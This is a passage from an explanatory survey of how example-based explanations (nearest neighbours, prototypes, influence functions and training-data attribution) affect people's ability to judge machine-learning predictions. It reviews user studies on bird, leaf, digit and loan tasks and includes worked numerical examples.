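| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The researchers trained the comparator on pairs of pictures. They matched each training picture with its nearest neighbours from the same class, and mismatched it with the nearest picture from each of the other likely classes. These mismatched pairs are hard to tell apart, so the comparator has to learn small differences between species. On the 200 bird species, combining the comparator with the classifier raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%, but only to 86.6% when the mismatches came from randomly chosen classes. The gains were smaller for cars (one to three points) and dogs (a point or less), and the combination took about seven times as long to run as the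 classifier alone.

When the researchers re-ranked the likely bird classes by similarity in the classifier's embedding alone, instead of using the comparator, accuracy fell to 60.2%. The embedding can find pictures of roughly the right kind of bird, but it is poor at telling look-alike species apart. Ordinary nearest-neighbour explanations use the same similarity measure.

Sixty lay volunteers from the researchers' institution then judged bird labels from the improved classifier. Each saw 30 pictures, drawn at random from a pool in which half of the labels were wrong, and said whether each label was correct. One group of 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely classes. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the group averages.

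| Pictures shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All judgements correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| One from each of five likely classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% | 0.82 |

The second group's accuracy was ten points higher than the first's. Part of that gap was luck, because the first group happened to receive more wrong labels (525) than right ones (465), and it judged the wrong ones badly. With an even mix, the gap would have been about eight points. The second group's higher d′ suggests that seeing pictures from rival classes helped people tell right labels from wrong. The pictures also made people more doubtful in general, since the second group turned down twice as many right labels as the first.

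That doubt would make people less accurate in ordinary use, where the improved classifier is wrong on only about one bird in nine. If people accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates there, those shown five neighbours from the predicted class would be right about 83% of the time, and those shown rival classes about 76%. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every label. Showing rival classes would be better only if the classifier erred on more than about 29% of pictures, or if missing a wrong label were over three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true for some medical findings, but hardly for naming birds.

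Even when they were shown the rival classes, people accepted half of the wrong labels. The right species was probably among the classes shown in most of these cases, since the original ResNet-50 has it among its five most likely classes in about four fifths of its errors. Many volunteers apparently could not tell which of five similar birds matched best. The experiment shows that one set of pictures was better than another, but not whether either was better than no pictures, because no group saw the label alone.

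### Similar in whose eyes?

People may find a classifier's nearest neighbours quite unlike the case they are judging. Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations lists this as a common pitfall, along with showing too few or too many examples. Search tools for pathologists address this mismatch by letting users refine what counts as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) instead trained the embedding on people's judgements of similarity in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*.

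They collected these judgements as triplets. A person looks at a reference picture and decides which of two other pictures is more like it. Training then minimises a sum of two penalties:

λ × (classification error) + (1 − λ) × max(d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0)

Here r is the reference picture, p is the picture that people found more similar to it, n is the other picture, and d is the straight-line distance in the embedding. The second penalty is zero when p is at least 1 closer to r than n is. If p is 2.0 from r and n is 2.5 from r, the penalty is 0.5, and training moves p closer to r or n farther away. The researchers set λ to 0.5 to weight the two penalties equally. With only the first penalty, the method would be an ordinary classifier. With only the second, it would learn which pictures look alike without learning their classes.

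Lay people then used example pictures to sort butterflies from moths and to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. With neighbours from the new embedding, they classified 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, which Liu and colleagues report as 15.3% higher than with neighbours from a network trained only to classify. For butterflies and moths, the gain was 34.8% over that ordinary network and 17.8% over a random baseline. On that task, people therefore did worse with the ordinary network's neighbours, the kind most explanation software shows, than with the random baseline.

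Participants in this study saw no model predictions, so the gains were in their own judgement. The study did not test whether the examples would help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice more reliably.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the examples. Neutral support shows the nearest case from every class and leaves the decision to the person. Persuasive support shows the nearest case from the predicted class and the farthest case from the other class. The researchers warn that persuasive support is likely to cause overreliance and may be unethical in practice, and they used it only to test the quality of the embedding.

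A simulation shows how strongly the persuasive choice can steer people. The researchers used pictures of two fictional insects whose species depends on head and body size, and programmed a simulated person to judge similarity by tail length and texture, which are unrelated to species. This person named the right species 76% of the time with neutral support from the new embedding and 100% of the time with persuasive support. Because the simulated person had no useful knowledge of the insects, the perfect score came entirely from being led to the classifier's answer. The classifier made no mistakes in this simulation, but if it had, the same choice of examples would presumably have led the person to repeat them.

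### Do examples of the predicted class only persuade?

The insect simulation contradicts half of the common idea, because the farthest insect in the persuasive pair is an example of the rival class. A rival example helps people tell the classes apart only if it is a plausible alternative. When it looks nothing like the present case, it makes the predicted class seem a better match.

Ford and Keane's 2025 experiment with Kannada digits is evidence that examples from the predicted class can do more than persuade. Every example came from the class that the classifier had named, yet the choice of examples changed how many errors people caught.

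Their method first uses LIME to find the parts of each training image that mattered most to the classifier. For each digit, it keeps the parts that recur across 1,000 images, then uses SAGE to check that hiding them lowers the classifier's confidence across the class. It also makes a typical image of the digit by taking the median value of every pixel. It then ranks the training images of the predicted digit by how closely they match the typical image in the important parts, and shows the top three. The ranking formula does not include the case the person has to judge, so the images shown depend mainly on the predicted class and are closer to prototypes than to neighbours.

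Participants who saw these images correctly judged whether the classifier was right in 70% of cases and misjudged it in 17%, compared with 65% and 21% for those who saw ordinary neighbours. The remaining answers were presumably at the midpoint of the rating scale. Participants who saw the typical images were also faster, at 12.9 seconds per digit against 15.7. Both groups rated right classifications almost the same, so the typical images seem to have helped people tell right classifications from wrong ones without making them more doubtful overall, which the rival-class birds did not do.

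Even so, the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were. Both groups found the examples more helpful when the classifier was right (about 4.4 out of 5) than when it was wrong (about 3.2), although help matters most when it is wrong.

The two experiments suggest that people reject a wrong label when the pictures let them see a mismatch. Typical cases of the predicted class can reveal one if the classes differ in ways a novice can see, as clean, centred digits do. Among look-alike birds, a mismatch is hard to see without the right species alongside for comparison. Nearest neighbours from the wrong class are the worst choice in both situations. The evidence is thin because both experiments were small and neither included a comparison with plain advice.

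### Photographs, charts and layouts

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, included plain advice, and they showed examples from the predicted class and its rivals together. Their 33 participants, all staff at a US national laboratory, decided whether to follow a classifier that identified leaves from ten species with 71% accuracy. Each person completed eight versions of the task with 27 leaves each, of which the classifier got 20 right, and learned after every decision whether the classifier had been correct.

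The software links every stored leaf to its closest neighbours. It then follows the shortest chains of links from the leaf being classified until they reach another species, and discards chains that never do. The examples are leaves from the predicted species, the nearest leaves from rival species, and the leaves in between. The researchers showed each leaf either as a grey photograph or as a rose chart, a circular diagram whose petals show the measurements the classifier used. They arranged the leaves as a grid with one column per species, as a tree that follows the chains, or as a network with all the links.

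Every version with examples led to more good decisions than advice alone. The overall effect had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.84. People also followed fewer wrong recommendations. Photographic examples reduced underreliance as well, but by less (d = 0.41).

People made good decisions far more often with photographs than with rose charts (d = 1.90), although the charts showed exactly what the classifier had used. Photographs contain details that the classifier never saw, and people could use them to check its answer. For catching errors, these details seem to have helped more than an accurate account of how the classifier worked.

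The layout mattered much less. With photographs, the three arrangements led to about equally good decisions, though participants found the grid the most helpful. With rose charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid, but most participants preferred the grid. Yang and colleagues recommend a grid when the individual cases are easy to read and a tree when they are not.

People shown photographs almost always made good decisions. Yang and colleagues present this as a combination that did much better than the person or the classifier alone, but none of the eight versions had people identify leaves without advice. With ten species and labelled photographs on the screen, many participants could perhaps have identified the leaf themselves, as they would with a field guide. Immediate feedback must have helped too, but a loan officer would not have it, because it may take years to learn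 whether a borrower defaults.

### Adjusting each example for its differences

With the explanations described so far, people have to work out for themselves whether the differences between an example and the present case matter. Estate valuers deal with such differences by taking a few similar houses with known prices, called comparables, and adjusting each price for every way that house differs from the one they are valuing. Zhang and colleagues turned this method into a form of explanation.

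The loan example in the first section shows how the adjustment works. The applicant scored 36 and her nearest neighbour scored 31. Raising his income by €2,000 to match hers adds two points, lowering his debt payments from 44% to 42% of income adds two, and reducing his loan by €1,000 adds one, for a total of 36. The officer can see that the two files are close and which differences account for the gap in their scores.

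This works neatly because the invented score changes at a constant rate, which the scores of real models seldom do. Suppose a model values a house of 100 square metres at €400,000 and the house in question has 120. If the model adds €2,000 for each of the first ten extra metres and €1,000 for each of the next ten, the right adjustment is €30,000. A constant €2,000 per metre would give €40,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore move from the comparable house to the present one in small steps and use the model's own value at each step. Each intermediate house is a counterfactual version of the comparable. The software looks for a path on which few features change at a time, each feature changes only once, and the values do not go up and then down again.

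The researchers compared this stepwise version with three simpler ones: comparables without adjustment, a straight trend line fitted through the comparables, and adjustments at a constant rate. In their user studies, participants were most accurate with the stepwise version, and it gave the narrowest uncertainty bounds. It also followed the model's own values most closely.

That closeness to the model is a drawback for anyone judging the advice, because the steps repeat the model's errors. If the model overvalues large houses, the steps will lead to a price that is too high. The person can notice this only if a step looks unreasonable, such as ten extra metres adding €100,000, and that takes some knowledge of what houses cost.

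## Do prototypes help people follow and check a model's decisions?

In Ford and Keane's experiment, people spotted more errors when they saw typical Kannada digits, which stood for a whole class, than when they saw the nearest neighbours. Prototypes are also meant to stand for a class. Some are whole cases, such as the typical defaulter in the loan example, and others are parts, such as a patch of a training picture that shows a bird's neck. Parts can, in principle, let people follow the model's arithmetic.

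Designers distinguish typical cases from similar ones, but users may not. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for designing explanations for people without technical training, defines a similar example as one that shares the present case's features, whatever the model predicts for it, and a typical example as one that has the same prediction, whatever its features. In 2019 the researchers recruited 32 lay people around Vancouver and showed them cards illustrating 12 forms of explanation. Participants chose and ranked the cards for imagined tasks, such as pricing a house or checking their risk of diabetes.

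Jin and colleagues concluded that typical cases can reveal problems in a model, but that users may not understand what a typical case is. Without a clear label, the loan officer might mistake the typical defaulter for a poorly matched nearest neighbour, since both are files of other people who defaulted. Their interviews collected opinions about mock-ups, so they don't show whether typical cases lead to better decisions.

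### Typical scenes from a driving program

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, measured people's judgement. Their model learned by trial and error to drive a car round a track in a simple video game. The researchers recorded many scenes as embeddings and sorted them by the dominant control: accelerate, brake, left or right. A small network then learned a central point for each control, and the recorded scene nearest to that point became the prototype. They rebuilt the model to choose its actions by comparing the present scene with these prototypes, and it drove as well as before (an average game score of 220.9, against 219.6).

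Two groups of 25 people then looked at 20 scenes and rated whether the car would drive safely on a five-point scale. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the car drove safely, and ten from an altered version with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed. The groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. In the scenes where the car failed, the people with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety.

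This is one of the few prototype experiments with a no-explanation group, but the evidence is weak. Vamshi and Yang describe the difference in words and a chart, without averages or a significance test. Every failure also took place in an unfamiliar setting and every success in a familiar one, so a participant could do well by doubting any scene that looked unlike the prototypes, without understanding how the program drives. That habit would be useful on unfamiliar roads but would not expose a mistake on a familiar one. The mention of millions of simulations may also have reassured the comparison group.

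### How a prototype-part network classifies a picture

Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet, in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*. For the 200 bird species in CUB, it has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. As in the patch-matching classifiers, an ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of patches, and every prototype is a list of numbers as long as a patch's. For each prototype, the software finds the nearest patch in the picture and converts the squared distance between them, d², into a similarity score:

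similarity = log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The last layer of the network multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

Suppose the network had to separate only two water birds, the western grebe and the red-breasted merganser, and had two prototypes for each. The distances and weights here are invented, and ε is 0.0001.

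| Prototype | Nearest patch in the new picture | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe's neck | Neck | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Grebe's bill | Bill | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Merganser's crest | Back of the head | 0.17 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Water beside a merganser | Water | 0.04 | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

The grebe scores 6.1 and the merganser 5.2, so the model answers grebe, with a probability of just over 70%. A user who sees these four pairs of patches can check the addition and see that most of the merganser's total comes from water, which is a poor reason for naming a species.

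During training, the network learns to give right answers, to place some patch of each picture near a prototype of its own species, and to keep patches away from the prototypes of other species. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so that users can be shown a real image. Using prototypes can lower or raise accuracy. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report 78.0% accuracy on birds for a ProtoPNet built on the network ResNet-152, against 81.5% for ResNet-152 itself. With the older VGG19, the ProtoPNet scored 78.0%, against 75.1% for VGG19 itself.

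Researchers call such networks interpretable by design because the sum the user sees is part of the calculation that produced the answer. But 2,000 comparisons are too many for a user to read, so users usually see only the ten prototypes with the highest scores. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) checked how often those ten alone gave the same answer as the full network. For ProtoPNet, they usually did. For ProtoPool, a later design in which species share prototypes, the answer stayed the same for only 12% of bird pictures, and for only 39% when the researchers kept 100 of its 202 prototypes.

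### Can people tell a right prediction from a wrong one?

Kim and colleagues (2022) built HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test such claims on people. They applied it to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants rated how similar prototypes were to the matching parts of a picture, judged whether predictions were right, and tried to work out which class the model had chosen.

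Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, asked the same question about right and wrong predictions with a different kind of prototype. EPIC explains an already trained classifier, in which each number in a patch's list (each channel) usually reflects a mixture of visual features. It learns a matrix that unmixes the channels and multiplies the final weights by the matrix's inverse, so every prediction stays the same. Success is measured by purity, the share of a patch's total strength that lies in one channel. A patch with the values (3, 4) has a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its purity in the first channel is 3/5. If the matrix turns the values into (5, 0), the purity is 1. The user then sees the five training pictures that activate each important channel most strongly.

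For each of two datasets, 60 online participants answered 20 questions. They saw a picture with the explanation and said whether the prediction was right and how confident they were. The table compares their answers with those for InfoDisent, a related method that changes the classifier's last layer, and with figures for ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM that appear to come from HIVE. The d′ values are calculated from the published averages.

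| Explanation | Pictures | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | Birds | 72.4% | 32.8% | 0.15 |
| InfoDisent | Birds | 80.7% | 42.7% | 0.68 |
| EPIC | Birds | 61.1% | 29.4% | −0.26 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | ImageNet | 70.8% | 44.8% | 0.42 |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 55.3% | 0.39 |
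| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 44.7% | 0.22 |

With ProtoPNet's prototypes, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. They did better than with the heatmap, but still told right predictions from wrong ones only weakly. People did worse with EPIC. Borycki and colleagues emphasise that EPIC's users trusted the right predictions, and concede that they had trouble spotting the wrong ones, as users of other methods do. This understates the problem for birds, where participants accepted about 71% of the wrong predictions and only 61% of the right ones, so the explanations, if anything, misled them.

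The rows come from different participants judging different classifiers, so small gaps between them mean little. None of the rows has a comparison group that saw the advice without an explanation. In the 2022 experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, people judging bird labels with only a confidence score had a d′ of 1.05, higher than any value in this table. That experiment used a different classifier and different pictures, but the comparison gives no reason to think that prototypes help people catch errors.

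### What people can work out from the parts

People can often guess a class from its prototypes even when they don't find most of the prototypes totally useful. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues showed 15 users the prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, and asked them to name each class. The users were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, which doesn't tie its prototypes to particular classes. After learning the correct class, they rated each prototype and found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful.

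These results are compatible because a single good prototype can be enough to identify the class. Of the ten prototypes for snowmobiles, some showed the whole vehicle, several showed skis, and others showed background. Someone who recognises the vehicle can ignore the rest, but the network adds up the evidence from all ten. A person who names the class correctly may therefore still misunderstand why the network chose it.

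Davoodi and colleagues ran larger tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, partly in reply to HIVE. They objected that people disagree about what the points on a fine rating scale mean, so they had workers choose between examples instead of rating them. They also criticised the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around its patches, which can include parts of the bird when the strongest response is in the background, and instead outlined the exact region of strong response. They trained six prototype-part networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. For comparison, they added ACE, a method that picks out recurring image parts but does not classify.

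Workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant and identifying part of the animal or car, and whether it resembled the patch the network had matched with it. In the last test, they guessed the network's answer from its ten strongest prototypes. The table gives the percentages of prototypes accepted, matches accepted and answers guessed correctly.

| Method | Prototype shows a good part | Prototype resembles matched patch | Network's answer guessed |
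|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks that people can follow these networks, because the task was easy. Each prototype came with a number for its class and a confidence level, so a worker could add up the numbers without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every picture for which ten prototypes did not give the same answer as the full network. Even on the remaining pictures, workers found it hard to follow ProtoPool, whose prototypes count towards several classes at once. None of the tests had workers judge whether a prediction was right.

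### Alike to the network, unlike to the eye

The middle column has the lowest figures. Even for TesNet, the best of the networks, workers found the prototype and the matched patch alike only 43% of the time. So a user who is told that a patch "looks like" a prototype will often see no resemblance.

One cause is that these networks learn to place a picture nearer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of the others, which doesn't require it to be close to any of them. If every squared distance in the grebe example were ten times as large, the grebe would still win, by 2.9 to 1.7, although no patch would be a close match. Davoodi and colleagues saw this when they gave TesNet one prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It still classified about 88% of pictures correctly, but the patches it matched with the prototypes looked very different from them.

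The display adds to the problem because the network's grid is coarse and each patch's numbers depend on a much larger area of the picture than the box on the screen. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that a prototype of a snowmobile's skis was matched with wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle. They also tried tracing the response back to individual pixels, which gave tighter outlines, but for one merganser prototype this highlighted the beak although the prototype showed the back of the head.

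Small changes to a picture can also disrupt the matching. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes was a piece of background from a picture of another species. ProtoTree's path to its answer did not change, possibly because it has far fewer prototypes and they lie farther apart. On a set of artificial pictures of simple shapes, all of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class showed background, but its accuracy was still high.

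This makes the explanation hard to use as a check. A strange match may mean the network is wrong, but most of the networks were right on at least 70% of their test pictures, so many strange matches must have accompanied right answers. Someone who rejected every prediction with a strange match would reject a lot of good advice. Liu and colleagues trained an embedding on people's judgements of similarity, which tackles the mismatch more directly, but they used it to choose whole pictures, not parts.

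### Several pictures for each prototype

Ma and colleagues offer another remedy, which largely keeps the network's measure of similarity and tries to make it easier to interpret. A single patch of a red-throated hummingbird doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture. Their method, ProtoConcepts, therefore turns each prototype from a point in the embedding into a ball. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, and the user sees several training patches from inside it. For the male hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the red throat was the important feature. ProtoConcepts showed several patches with grey heads and a change of colour towards the breast, but the throat could be red or grey.

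The balls can be too small or too large. In one version with 202 prototypes, a small starting radius left only about 61 balls containing any training patch, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% after the researchers removed the empty balls. A slightly larger radius kept about 188 prototypes and an accuracy of 85.2%. A ball that is too large would mix unrelated patches, and the user would learn nothing from it.

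In the user study, people saw ten bird pictures, each with the prototypes for the network's two most likely species but without the probabilities, and chose the species they thought the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's single patches (p = 0.003). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so ProtoPNet's prototypes alone gave people almost no help in predicting its answer. Davoodi and colleagues' workers correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's answers, probably because they could also see class numbers and confidence levels.

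Showing more pictures seems to narrow the gap only slightly. EPIC also shows several pictures for each prototype, and users in a similar test correctly guessed the class it predicted 55.0% of the time for birds and 56.8% for ImageNet. Both figures are significantly better than chance but of little practical use. The highest figure Borycki and colleagues list for birds, with any method, is 67.9%.

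*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create prototypes that strongly activate a single channel, so that a hospital, for example, could explain a classifier without showing patients' images. Participants picked the better-fitting explanation 73% of the time on ImageNet, and less often on birds. The article compares this with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks differed. ProDG's users chose between prototypes for likely classes and prototypes for random ones, which is much easier than choosing between a classifier's two most likely classes. The article doesn't report how many people took part.

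## Does it help to see the training cases that most influenced an answer?

Designers choose neighbours and prototypes for what those cases look like, and influential training cases for what the model learned from them. Seeing the influential cases gives the person deciding some idea of where the advice came from, which could be useful if it came from a few odd records.

### When the most influential case is not the most similar

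Suppose the bank in the loan example also trains a model to predict what share of a loan it will lose. The model multiplies a single weight by the borrower's debt payments, measured in tenths of income. The bank has five past loans to train it on, and the weight that fits them best (by least squares) is 2. A new applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt payments therefore gets a prediction of 4 × 2 = 8%. The last two columns show what the prediction would be if each borrower were left out of the training data, first by retraining and then by the estimate explained below.

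| Past borrower | Debt payments (share of income) | Share of loan lost | Prediction without this borrower, retrained | Prediction without this borrower, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 8.04% | 8.04% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 8.13% | 8.12% |
| C | 40% | 8% | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| D | 50% | 8% | 8.53% | 8.40% |
| E | 70% | 16% | 6.90% | 7.44% |

Borrower C matches the applicant exactly, so a nearest-neighbour search would return him. Deleting his record doesn't change the prediction, because the other four loans lead to the same weight. Borrower E is as unlike the applicant as anyone in the table, yet deleting his record lowers the prediction to 6.9%. His record has a large effect on the weight because he cost the bank more than the model predicts and had the heaviest debts.

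Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found the same kind of disagreement in image classifiers. They trained two classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, then chose a test picture of a fish that both classified correctly. One classifier compared raw pixels, and its most influential training cases were mostly the pictures nearest to the test picture. The other was a neural network with only its last layer retrained. Some of the training pictures that most helped it classify the fish correctly were of dogs, and these were very different from the fish even in the network's internal representation. A picture of a dog can help by shifting the boundary between the two classes, but a person shown it as the explanation for "fish" would struggle to understand why.

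Another of Koh and Liang's examples shows better how influential cases might help someone judge advice. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 young children, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights did not reveal this problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. A doctor who saw that a prediction for a child depended so heavily on four other children would have good reason to doubt it, though Koh and Liang did not test this with doctors.

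### Estimating influence without retraining

The formula that researchers use in place of retraining is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is a training case, z_test is the case in question, θ̂ is the trained model's weights and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇L has one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss on a case changes as that weight changes. The gradient on the right therefore describes how z influences the weights, and the one on the left describes how much each weight affects the error on z_test.

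The inverse of H, the Hessian, stands between them. H measures how steeply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. In directions where it curves steeply, the other training cases keep the weights from moving far, so H⁻¹ shrinks the effect of z. The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on z_test changes as z counts for more in training. Each of the n training cases has a share of 1/n, so removing z changes the loss on z_test by about −I/n. If removing z would raise that loss, z was helping the model with z_test.

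The same steps give the effect on a prediction. If the bank's small model uses half the squared error as its training loss, Borrower E's pull is his debt times the amount by which his loss exceeded the prediction, 7 × 2 = 14. The curvature is 20. Removing him, one case of five, therefore lowers the weight by 14 ÷ 20 ÷ 5 = 0.14, to 1.86, and the applicant's prediction falls to 4 × 1.86 = 7.44%.

Retraining gives 6.90%, so the estimated change is in the right direction but only about half the actual size. The formula describes very small changes in how much a case counts, but deleting E changes this model a lot. The estimates for the other borrowers are close. One record seldom matters this much in a data set of thousands.

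### Why the estimates are unreliable for large networks

The formula also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training has reached it. For a neural network, many sets of weights can fit the data about equally well, and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so the software adds a small constant to it (damping). The Hessian is also too large to invert directly, so the software approximates the calculation. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for a network that had not finished training, but that network had only 2,616 weights.

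*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. In a very small network that classified iris flowers, the estimated and actual rankings of training cases had a correlation of 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. The quality of the estimates also varied with the test case. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates.

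In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the mismatch to retraining itself. A network retrained from random weights may settle on a different solution, and a half-trained network changes with further training whichever case is missing. They found that the formula more closely approximates the effect of adjusting the existing network to do without the case while keeping its predictions much as they were.

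Influence estimates may be good enough for a developer looking for mislabelled records, as Bae and colleagues argue, but they are less suitable for a loan officer. "This applicant would have been approved if we had never lent to that borrower" is a claim about what the model would do if it were retrained without that borrower's record, and an influence estimate for a large network cannot support it.

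### What developers and end users asked for

Training data attribution methods trace a model's output to cases in its training data. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Elisa Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with AI in fields such as health, human resources and autonomous driving. Six built models and four only used them. The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts and spoke to each for 30 to 60 minutes. None had heard of training data attribution, so they were responding to an idea the interviewer had just described.

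The end users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust a system. One of them, a doctor, had used heatmaps on radiology images and complained that a highlighted patch of lung did not explain why the model had named one condition and not another. The doctor wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's, but had little time for explanations. Chatbot users hoped for training examples that would add information or teach them to ask better questions. The doctor's request was for nearest neighbours, and none of these end users asked for the training case whose removal would change the answer most.

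The developers spent much of their time cleaning and choosing data, and traced many faults to the data. They were interested in mislabelled and unusual records, and in cases close to or far from the model's decision boundary. One doubted that they could learn much about a model trained on a large data set from a single record, and would have preferred information about whole collections of records.

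A second study, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Elisa Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), drew on the same ten interviews. The 2023 article had described end users as open to the idea, but the 2024 one concluded that training data generally did not interest them and that the method suited developers better. The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience of building models, but no end users.

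Each participant imagined working for a company with a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app, and saw one mistake by each model. They used a mock-up of a debugging tool to choose which information about the training data would best help them understand each mistake. They could define influence as the effect of removing a training case, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight. They could measure that effect by the loss or by one of two probabilities, and display one to ten cases.

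In 64% of answers, participants chose to see ten cases, the most the tool allowed, and nobody chose to see just one. They disagreed about which change to the cases they wanted to see the effect of. About 38% of answers were for removing them, 39% for giving them extra weight and 23% for changing their labels, with no statistically significant preference. Participants' choices tended to follow their theories about what had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspected that the data lacked variety wanted to know what adding cases would do.

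Influence functions may be inaccurate for the groups of cases that developers want to see. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the model a great deal, and the standard estimate may then be well off, as it was for borrower E. They propose adding a term to the formula for groups. The survey recorded only preferences, so it does not show that seeing ten cases would have helped anyone find the cause of a mistake sooner than seeing one.

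### Trust, and two ways to misread an influential case

In one experiment, people judging a model's predictions could inspect training cases with different degrees of influence on those predictions, while sensors recorded their skin response and pulse (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, 2019). Seeing the cases raised trust only when the cases were highly influential and the model performed well. It is a good sign that trust did not rise for the poor model. But a good model also makes mistakes, and trusting all its predictions more would not help people find them.

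A person may also draw the wrong lesson from an influential case. The 2022 paper *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* warns that people may assume the model linked the training case to the current case through one shared feature when it used another. The officer who sees the prosperous defaulter from the first section might conclude that the model counts large loans against applicants, when his case had instead affected how it treats debt payments. She would then expect the wrong advice on the next application.

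*AIDE* (Nematov, 2024) describes software that selects influential cases to suit the user's purpose. It shows more kinds of case to someone investigating a wrong prediction than to someone interpreting a correct one. This works for a developer who already knows a prediction is wrong, but not for the loan officer, who still has to decide whether it is correct.

### Tracing a language model's text to its training documents

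A language model's answer has no single label to explain, and its training data may run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one version on all the text and another without the sentences that carried certain facts or grammatical patterns. They then checked whether the estimates ranked the omitted sentences highly for the facts and patterns that only the first version had learned.

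On average they did, but the results for facts were weak. At best, 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both things a fact connects, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of them, and some were fragments like a city name followed by a date. Such sentences may well have shaped the answer, since a model can learn partly from separate mentions, but they wouldn't help a reader judge whether the answer is true.

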